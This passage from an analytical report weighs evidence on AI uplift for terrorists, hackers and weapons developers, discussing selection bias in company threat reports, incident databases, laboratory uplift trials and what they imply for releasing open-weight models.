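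Other extremists seem to be taking up chatbots in less organised ways. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that they had seen people on Telegram share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits these reports better than predictions of sudden change.

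### What goes unseen

Nearly all the documented cases involve hosted models, but misuse of downloaded weights mostly goes unseen, so we can't infer from these cases that attackers prefer hosted models. One Chinese military researcher ran a separate model on an internal network, which Anthropic discovered only because the researcher also used Claude. The engineers in Yemen had built simulation software that would keep working after their ban. Even hosted misuse can leave few records. The virology platform, for example, used a service that retained no data.

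Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, so they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic also analyzed a larger set of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. But this set includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and requests to write malware may be easier to detect than requests to research a victim.

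Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its finding that none of the malicious cyber activity in the 2026 cases involved Fable or Mythos. The finding is consistent with outside tests of Fable 5's filters, but the public could use Fable for only about two months of the period, and the investigators may have missed some misuse.

Incident databases add another distortion because they depend on press reports. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a news article. It states as fact that chatbots "directly improved" the group's abilities, although the underlying study's evidence is former members' accounts. Counting the entry and each news story separately would also count that one study several times.

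Trials have different gaps. Attackers may be more determined than the volunteers or have help from colleagues. Most trials also measure only technical skill, and laboratory tasks would not show whether AI makes plotters harder to detect. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* points out that AI could do this, for instance by reducing plotters' need to contact other people. A plotter who asks a chatbot instead of an accomplice has one fewer person who might inform the police, even if the chatbot's advice is no better than the accomplice's.

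### Comparing trials with incidents

In both trials and incidents, models added most to work done on a computer. Novices with models did far better on Zhang and colleagues' questions but not clearly better in the laboratory. Hackers delegated most of an intrusion to Claude, whereas the group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A single failed launch is weak evidence, since experienced rocket engineers have them too. In both trials and incidents, users also lost time to the models' confident mistakes about things like DNA or stolen passwords.

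The trials mostly tested novices, but the virologists and weapons engineers in Anthropic's cases already had training and equipment. A weak result for novices therefore gives little reassurance about experts, who can recognise bad advice. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, partly because experts are difficult to recruit.

### Old models and new releases

The laboratory trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. A null result from 2025 can't show whether those newer models are safe to release, especially since many of the old models' mistakes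 have disappeared.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the filters. This approach is reasonable for hosted models when a few months of higher risk would be tolerable, but it doesn't work for open-weight models.

The 2025 trial is more useful for judging open-weight models about as capable as those it tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on biology tests, so the trial is some evidence that releasing gpt-oss gave novices little help in the laboratory, although better tools and more practised users could get more out of the same weights. The trial offers much less reassurance about releasing the weights of a model as strong as the best hosted ones of late 2026, and a developer considering that would need a new trial. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million,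 which a large AI company can afford, but METR says the main obstacle is finding skilled people to run such a trial. The 2025 trial occupied a team of four for more than a year.
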